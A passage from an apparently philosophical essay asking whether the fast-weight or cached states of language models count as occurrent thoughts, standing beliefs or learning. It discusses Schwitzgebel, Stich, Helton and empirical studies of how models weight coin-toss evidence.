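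Where information is stored then has no direct bearing on belief. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel describes an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. If it is disposed to act, think and feel like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it believes they are hideous. A matrix and a cache that gave a model the same dispositions would therefore give it the same beliefs. He regards counting a person's stored beliefs as a pseudo-puzzle, and would presumably regard counting the beliefs in a matrix the same way.

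The model has roughly the same dispositions on pages twenty and forty. It would answer "Rome" if asked on either page, though someone only asks on page forty. The saved state is a less clear case, because a machine that is switched off doesn't answer anything. Schwitzgebel allows for excusing conditions, under which a person still has a disposition that fails to show itself. Joe still believes he has beer when he blacks out, and a model that will resume in the morning seems to be in a similar position. The excuse is weaker if nobody intends to load the file again, and it no longer applies after a reset, because the model has lost the disposition itself.

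Dispositions can also be incomplete. In Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his route to work is closed, and realises he will have to go another way. He drives towards the bridge anyway on each of the next two days. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't.

A fast-weight model could easily be like Ben, because it retrieves a fact only when the current text produces a suitable query. It might answer "Rome" when asked where Anna lives, but recommend a restaurant in Lisbon when asked where she could have dinner tonight. Needle-in-a-haystack tests cover little beyond the direct question, so a model could get a perfect score on them with only a small part of the pattern.

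On this account, the pattern includes conscious experiences, such as Joe's surprise, so a system without any experience could be at most a borderline believer. For such systems Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief*", which covers the behaviour and the inferences but not consciousness. If Anna's address in the matrix is any kind of belief, calling it a "belief*" is easier to defend than calling it a belief.

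### The role of the stored content

On representational accounts, a belief is content inside the system that plays a certain role. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling a language model's internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, it should be coherent (so that the model doesn't treat a statement and its negation as both true), it should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

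They want to find a representation of truth, a way for the model to mark a claim as true or false and then act on the mark. A stored pair doesn't obviously include one. The document might contain the statement that Anna lives in Rome, the statement that Boris falsely claimed she does, or a request to suppose she does. A layer could write nearly the same pair in all three cases, while other layers record the difference. Chalmers makes the related point that we can know which proposition a system represents without knowing whether the system believes it, wants it or merely supposes it.

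The role also depends on the slow weights. If the engineer loaded the saved matrix into a model with different slow weights, the queries would no longer match the keys, and the vector (3, 1) would no longer stand for Rome. So the file is at most part of a belief, which also includes the model that can use the file.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply a similar idea to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files that store the agent's observations and plans. They argue that the sentences in an agent's memory file are the best candidates for its beliefs, because the surrounding program makes them guide what the agent does. A file can play that role between uses, so their argument also supports treating a saved state as a belief. The parallel is imperfect, since anyone can read a sentence in a memory file without the model.

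The table applies these accounts to the four cases. The first row uses the simple mapping of thoughts to activations and classifies the matrix by origin.

| Account | Being read | Unread | Saved to disk | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts are activations | Occurrent | Occurrent | Unclear, since nothing is being computed | Nothing left |
| O'Brien and Opie | The reading may be explicit | Potentially explicit | Potentially explicit at most, and only once reloaded | Nothing left |
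| Ramsey and colleagues | A belief only if it is separable and can act alone | The same, but idle | The same, if the file counts as part of the system | Nothing left |
| Schwitzgebel | A disposition that shows itself | A disposition that doesn't | An excused disposition, if someone will restart the model | No disposition |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Belief-like to the degree that it meets the four requirements | The same, if the model would use it when needed | The same, with the original slow weights | Nothing left |

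The accounts agree only about the reset, which doesn't help us decide whether the state is an occurrent thought or a standing belief, because either can end.

### Whether a stored pair is a belief

In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one a person already has and isn't thinking about. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a new belief when the question comes up. Someone who knows that Anna lives in Rome has probably never formed a belief about whether she lives north of the equator, but would immediately agree that she does if asked.

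A matrix doesn't distinguish between a value the model wrote and one it returns only because keys overlap. In the earlier example, the matrix held (0, 2) at the key (1, 0) and also returned (0, 1.2) for (0.6, 0.8), where the model had written nothing. Writing (0, 1.2) there as well would have left the matrix unchanged, because the delta rule would have had no error to correct. Audi's distinction therefore depends on the history of the matrix, which its numbers don't record. A transformer's cache does record it, because the cache has entries only for what was stored.

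Ramsey and colleagues' network is a small example of the same thing. It classified "Cats have legs" as true, although the statement was not in its training set. It's hard to say whether the network had already stored this or could only produce it when asked.

The distinction is clearer for the last two cases. A saved state preserves what the model had already stored. After the reset, the model could read the document again and reach the same answer, but that is only a rather remote disposition to believe. If that counted as belief, people would believe the contents of every book on their shelves.

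In 1978, Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, psychological states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. When you understand a sentence, for example, your mind uses information about grammar that you can't report and can't combine freely with the rest of what you know. Stich took these two features, lack of conscious access and isolation from most inferences, to separate subdoxastic states from beliefs.

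Many of the pairs in a fast-weight layer are probably subdoxastic. A layer might store that the subject of the current sentence is plural, or that a quotation is still open, and use that information only to choose the next word. Even the pair for Anna's address can affect the answer only through one layer's queries and the vectors that layer passes on. Calling that pair a belief would be strange because several layers may each store a fragment of the same fact.

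The better candidate for a belief is the information about Anna across all the layers, together with the slow weights that can read it. Researchers could test this by swapping states, as described earlier, between copies of a model that have read different addresses for Anna. If exchanging every layer's matrix changed the model's answers about her city, country and nearest airport, the information would be available for inference, as Stich's criterion requires. If it changed only the answer to the direct question, the information would look more isolated. This test could not measure conscious access, which Stich also had in mind.

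### A behavioural test

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it will do. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 separate responses, of which three were estimates of how likely something was and 13 were decisions that depended on it, including bets at various odds.

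They then assumed that all 16 responses depend on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the responses correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Less capable models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the researchers described the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

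In an experiment that bears more directly on recurrent states, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times and give several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The slow weights were identical throughout, so this part of the variation must have come from the text in the context and the state the model built from it. A model's context can therefore give it something that behaves like a belief but lasts only as long as that context.

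The study doesn't show where the belief is, and it wasn't designed to test fast weights. The models could also read each case as they responded, whereas Anna's address has to be retained through thirty pages of unrelated text. All the questions concerned one yes-or-no matter and called for a single response, and the researchers say that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with 13 thresholds would pass the test perfectly.

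The method would nevertheless suit a fast-weight model well. Researchers could save the state on page twenty, restart many copies from it, and ask each copy a different question about Anna. No copy's answer would affect another's, whereas a person's answer to one question may affect their answer to the next. If one hypothesis about where Anna lives predicted all the copies' answers, that would be much better evidence of a standing belief than a single correct answer of "Rome".

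### The case for each answer

One argument for calling the state occurrent is that it belongs to a single episode of processing. The document creates it, every token may change it, and it ends when the document does. A person following a long argument also keeps earlier steps in mind without rehearsing them, and we would usually count that as part of thinking about the argument. On this view, a saved state is an interrupted thought. That is a reasonable description of material the model keeps returning to, but it fits Anna's address on page twenty badly, since the model may process thousands of tokens without the address making any noticeable difference.

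The view that the state is a short-lived standing belief fits the four cases better. You may believe all afternoon that your car is on level four of a car park, hardly think about it, and forget it by the next day, but it is a standing belief while it lasts. On this view, the address on page twenty is a belief not in use, the question on page forty makes it active, the saved state is like sleep, and the reset is complete forgetting. The distinction does not require standing beliefs to be stored in slow weights. This view assumes that the model can use the address for more than one kind of question, which needs testing for each model.

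Much of what these states contain is best described as neither an occurrent thought nor a standing belief. Pairs that only help with grammar are subdoxastic, and some states may hold no particular facts. The updated weights in TTT-E2E, for example, improved its predictions but didn't help it find a planted pass-key. If they mostly adapt the model to the text in general, this is more like getting used to an author than believing something the author wrote. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, or that beliefs must be stored as separate objects, could also answer "neither" for Anna's address.

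Whether the state is a standing belief can also be a matter of degree, because accounts of belief require several things that come in degrees. The model may use Anna's address in many inferences or only a few, and erasing it may disturb other facts a lot or hardly at all. These degrees are different from the model's confidence. A forgetting factor of 0.5 shrinks the value for Rome from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), but if a later layer rescales its input, the model may answer "Rome" as confidently as before. The degrees can also vary independently of each other. For example, a model might keep Anna's address completely separate from every other fact and still use it only when someone asks where she lives.

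## Whether updating the state is thinking or learning

In the ordinary sense of the words, thinking uses the information a person already has, and learning changes that information. Someone who knows that Anna lives in Rome and that Rome is in Italy can conclude by thinking alone that she lives in Italy. To find out that she has moved to Lisbon, they have to read it or hear it from someone.

Some cases are both thinking and learning. If you work out in your head that 17 times 24 is 408, you learn the answer just by thinking. If someone asks again a minute later, you can remember it instead of repeating the calculation.

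Language models that write out their reasoning do something similar. Suppose a fast-weight model reads in a document that Anna arrived in Rome in 2019 and left after three years, and then generates "so she left in 2022" while reasoning. Those tokens pass through the same layers as the document did, so the model writes the year into its matrix by the same rule and may later be able to retrieve it without repeating the sum. We therefore can't tell from the update rule whether an update is thinking or learning.

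How the model uses an update is a better guide to whether it is thinking or learning. When a DeltaNet tracks parity by flipping the sign of a stored value, each sign is useful only until the next step, like a running total in mental arithmetic, so it seems natural to call the flips thinking. It seems just as natural to say that the model learns Anna's address, but if learning requires belief, storing the address may not be enough.

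### Beliefs have to be open to revision

In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) argues that people are always able to revise their beliefs in response to strong evidence against them. If you believe there is coffee in the pot and then see that the pot is empty, you ought to give up the belief. But you can only be rationally obliged to revise a mental state if you are able to revise it. So a state you can't revise, whatever the evidence, isn't a belief. It may be a supposition, a pretence or a thought you are entertaining.

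The ability to revise a belief has to come from skills and mental mechanisms that the person has now. Someone who can't read Mandarin has no obligation to correct a belief because of a Mandarin text, even though they could take lessons. Revising a belief can mean holding it less strongly, suspending it or dropping it. Revision has to be something the person does, but it need not be voluntary, just as we recognise a friend's voice without choosing to. A stubborn person who could revise a belief but seldom does still has the belief. Helton presents revisability as one requirement among others, so a matrix doesn't hold beliefs just because a model can overwrite it.

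The step from "ought" to "can" is controversial. Mizrahi's *Does ‘ought’ imply ‘can’ from an epistemic point of view?* offers a counterexample in which someone ought to believe something they cannot believe. Helton's premise is about revising beliefs, not forming them, so she might be able to defend a narrower principle. Her conclusion is plausible even without the argument, because a state that no evidence could change looks more like a fixed assumption than a belief.

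Goldstein and Levinstein consider how a sceptic could use this argument against language models. Developers freeze the weights after training, so a model might seem unable to revise anything. They reply that models change their minds within a conversation, because they respond to corrections and learn from examples in the prompt. They cite Xie and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 improved with more examples much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. The model loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, but people also forget things.

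They also describe a fallback position in case a model's standing representations are in its frozen weights. Those representations can't respond to evidence, so on Helton's view they aren't beliefs. The model could still have occurrent beliefs, because its activations do change in response to evidence. The frozen representations would continue to guide what the model does and infers, but they wouldn't be subject to rational obligations.

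Fast weights make this fallback unnecessary for some information. While a DeltaNet processes page twenty, Anna's address is stored in the matrix but not in use. The model can replace the address on a later page, so if it is a standing belief, it is a revisable one. The same may be true of a transformer, which can find the newer address in its cache and answer with it, although the old entry remains in the cache.

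What the model learned in training is harder to revise. If a document reports that engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a DeltaNet could answer "Rome", but its slow weights would be the same as before, and after the reset it would answer "Paris" again. TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT come closer to revising the older knowledge because they change some of the trained matrices, but only until the reset. Helton's condition is about whether someone can revise a belief, and a revision that lasts a day might be enough. But if a person accepted the evidence every evening and had the old belief back every morning, we would start to doubt that they could really revise it.

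### Correcting an error and weighing evidence

A more serious objection is that a matrix can be rewritten without assessing any evidence. Suppose page one quotes the city register, which lists Anna in Rome, and on page ten a neighbour who has never met her claims that she lives in Lisbon. A careful reader would still believe she lives in Rome. The delta rule with b close to 1 replaces Rome with Lisbon, because it has no term for how reliable either source is.

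The slow weights could supply what the rule lacks, since they determine the value and the step size. A simple example shows how much depends on the step size. Suppose the state is a single number p, the estimated chance that a coin lands heads, and let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With a key of 1, the delta rule is

p ← p + b(x − p)

An observer who starts with no opinion about the coin and has seen k heads in n tosses should estimate the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is 0.5 both after one head in two tosses and after 20 heads in 40 tosses. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate should rise to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.512. The delta rule produces these estimates if b = 1/(n + 3), which is 1/5 in the first case and 1/43 in the second. With a constant b of 0.05, both estimates would rise to 0.525.

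So correcting an error and weighing evidence can be the same operation, provided that b shrinks as evidence accumulates. But p doesn't contain n, so the model has to keep a count somewhere else, perhaps under another key, and its slow weights have to turn that count into the right step size. To find out whether a trained model does this, we have to give it new evidence and measure how far its answer moves.

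Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, ran this kind of test on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They distinguish a belief's content, which is the prediction it gives now, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction is worth. To measure the weight, they gave a model old evidence with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and fitted its new estimate as

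p = c + aπ + Sκ

The term a measures how much of the old belief remains, and S measures how strongly the new tosses affect the estimate. The weight is w = ma/S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and m = 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. With the delta rule and a constant b of 0.05, w would be about 13 whether the old estimate came from 100 tosses or 10,000.

The models received the old evidence either as a record of each toss or as a summary that gave only the counts. An ideal observer would treat the two alike. Across the nine models, 64 old tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when given as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when given as a summary. Li and colleagues also paired records with summaries that led a model to the same estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models that they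 ran themselves, the two estimates moved by different amounts. The estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the other in four of these models, and the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far in the fifth.

Three of the nine models use a recurrent state in three of every four layers. Li and colleagues identify these layers as Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.8-27B and describe the same hybrid layout in two larger Qwen3.5 models. The table compares these three models with two Qwen models that use only attention. It shows what 64 tosses were worth when the models answered directly, giving either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the chance of heads on the next toss.

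| Model | Layers | Next 100 tosses: record | Next 100 tosses: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Hybrid | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | Attention only | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | Attention only | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |

The two kinds of model don't differ consistently. Both usually give a record too little weight, and both weight the same evidence differently when the question changes. The hybrids don't behave as though they used a constant step size, at least judging by Qwen3.8-27B. When that model predicted the next toss in a sequence, the weight it gave the record rose from 2.5 to 21 as the record grew from 8 tosses to 64, though its attention layers could be responsible for this.

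Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the weight of their evidence afresh from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B, which uses only attention, a record of 64 tosses and stopped everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2, even though the model had computed its vectors for the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view. A model with only fast weights can't look back at the text, so its state has to contain any information about how much evidence there was. The study included no such models.

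An experiment with planted answers hints that a recurrent state might affect how much of a planted answer remains after new evidence. Li and colleagues averaged a model's activations after coin-toss records with 75 percent heads and after records with 25 percent, and took the difference. They then added or subtracted this difference once in the activations at the end of another record, which changed the model's prediction without any tosses to support the change. After 16 new tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept at most 12 percent of the planted effect and Qwen3-8B at most 24 percent, compared with 42 and 43 percent of the effect of a real record. Qwen3.8-27B kept 34 to 61 percent of the planted effect but 29 percent of a real record's.

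Perhaps the recurrent layers wrote the planted answer into their matrices, where it lasted better. But Qwen3.8-27B also belongs to a newer generation of models, and Li and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. If the recurrent state is responsible, that would be good evidence that it stores information but poor evidence that the model is rational, since the model would be keeping an unsupported answer more persistently.

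In Qwen3.8-27B, copying activations from the last few positions of a long record into a short one failed to transfer the long record's weight. The short record was still worth about 2 tosses and the long one 21. The experiment did not copy the recurrent matrices, which could contain traces of all 64 tosses. Exchanging those matrices would better test whether fast weights store the strength of evidence along with the answer.

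When the prompt told the models to assume a certain probability, none of those whose answers could be read revised it in response to evidence when asked about the next 100 tosses. Helton would presumably count an assumption made on instruction as a supposition, so this isn't a failure of belief. A probability reported by a source is a harder case. Llama-3.1-8B left it unchanged when asked about the next 100 tosses but revised it when asked about the next toss, giving it the weight of 54 observations. The text before the question was the same, so whether the model could revise its answer depended on the question.

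Most of the problem disappeared when Li and colleagues let three models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B, reason in writing before they answered. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked out a proportion. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer usually matched the wrong count. For Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 179 of the 183 cases where the true count would have led to a different answer.

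So the models had all the evidence in their context from the start, but weighted it correctly only after writing down a total. Helton describes a person midway through a long proof who has all the evidence for a conclusion but no obligation to draw it, because they are at the limit of what they can process. A model that has to answer at once may be in a similar position. In these experiments, thinking both used what the model had learned from the text and put the evidence into a form from which the model could revise its answer properly.

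### A fixed function of everything it has read

One can describe all this without saying that the model learns anything from a document. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated belief or behaviour after context has accumulated, whether from attempts to persuade it or just from reading. The probability of an answer y to a question x changes from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where ∅ is an empty context and c is the accumulated one. The function p is the same in both expressions, so one could say that the model hasn't changed and is only responding to a longer input.

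Hoel (2026) relies on a similar picture in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, which argues that deployed language models are not conscious. A major reason he gives is that their structure is static, since they don't learn continually. Some systems could be replaced by a lookup table with the same inputs and outputs, and Hoel thinks language models are much closer to such tables than human brains are.

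This suggests a test: a system is static if a fixed table could replace it. For a fast-weight model, the result depends on what counts as one input. If each token is an input, the table has one row per token. After page one, the words "Anna lives in" should lead the model to predict "Rome", and after page ten, "Lisbon". Both predictions follow the token "in", so a table with one row for that token could not give both. The model can because its state changed between the two pages, so it is not static by this test.

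If each whole sequence is one input, the table has a row for every possible text. Because of the reset, the same text always produces the same probabilities, so the table can list them. With 100,000 possible tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows for texts of 1,000 tokens alone, but it only has to be possible in principle. With inputs defined this way, the model is static, even if it took a gradient step at every token.

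A transformer gives the same two results, because its cache changes from token to token and starts empty for each new sequence. So the test distinguishes a model with a reset from one without, but not fast weights from stored activations. If the operator never resets the model, it may respond differently to the same document the second time, and a table with one row per document would fail.

One could then build a larger table, with a row for every possible history since the model went into service. Such a table could replace any deterministic learner, however much it learned. If that were enough to make a system static, every deterministic learner would count as static, and the word would no longer be useful. Whether a system is static therefore depends on the unit of input. For someone having a single long conversation with a model, tokens are a sensible unit, since the model's responses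 change as the conversation goes on. For a company that runs the model for a year and resets it after every conversation, whole conversations make more sense, and by that measure the model is the same at the end of the year as it was at the start.

### Four marks of learning

There are several possible requirements for calling a change learning, and the weakest is that the change alters something the system stores. Every model discussed here meets this requirement, but so does a calculator with a memory button.

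Persistence is a more demanding criterion. A reasonable requirement is that the information remains available after attention has moved elsewhere. Anna's address meets it if the model can still retrieve it after twenty pages about other people, while a sign in the parity task lasts only until the next 1 in the string. If learning had to outlast the task, no model with a reset would learn from a document. That standard seems too strict for people. Someone can learn the names of everyone at a dinner and forget most of them within a week, and it would be odd to say they never learned them.

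Generalisation separates learning how to do something from recording examples. If a prompt contains ten words in a simple code with their translations, a model that has learned the code should be able to translate an eleventh. Adrian de Wynter argued in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2026) that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, but that experiments have to establish how good it is. De Wynter's tests controlled for memorisation, pre-training, the wording of prompts and differences between the examples and the test cases. With enough examples, accuracy depended little on the model or the style of the prompt. But the models relied on regularities in the examples, so they did worse when the test cases followed a different distribution, and their accuracy varied a lot between formally similar tasks.

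These results suggest that in-context learning is real but generalises less well than its name might suggest. They don't establish how well fast weights generalise, which depends on the keys the slow weights produce.

Responsiveness to evidence matters most when learning a fact. Someone can learn to follow a strong accent without weighing evidence, and TTT-E2E's adaptation to an author's style may be like that. Learning that Anna has moved is different, because the change should depend on whether there is good reason to think she has. The table applies the four marks to some of the cases.

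| Case | Changed store | Persistence | Generalisation | Responsiveness to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator stores a number | Yes | Until someone replaces or clears it | None | None |
| A DeltaNet tracks parity | Yes | Until the next 1 in the string | None from the stored sign | None, since the flips are steps in a computation |
| A DeltaNet stores Anna's address | Yes | Until later writes damage it or the reset erases it | To similar keys | Depends on the values and step sizes the slow weights produce |
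| A transformer stores Anna's address | Yes, in its cache | Until the cache is emptied | Real but limited, on de Wynter's results | Uneven, and better after written reasoning |
| TTT-E2E adapts to a book | Yes | Until the reset | To later passages of the book | Follows the actual next word, whether or not the text is true |

By these criteria, storing Anna's address is a modest kind of learning, and the case for calling it learning is stronger if the model gives more weight to the city register than to the neighbour. The year the model calculated meets the same criteria as a year it found in the document. Writing it into the matrix is both a step in the model's thinking and a form of learning. If the calculation was wrong, the matrix will store the wrong year equally well.
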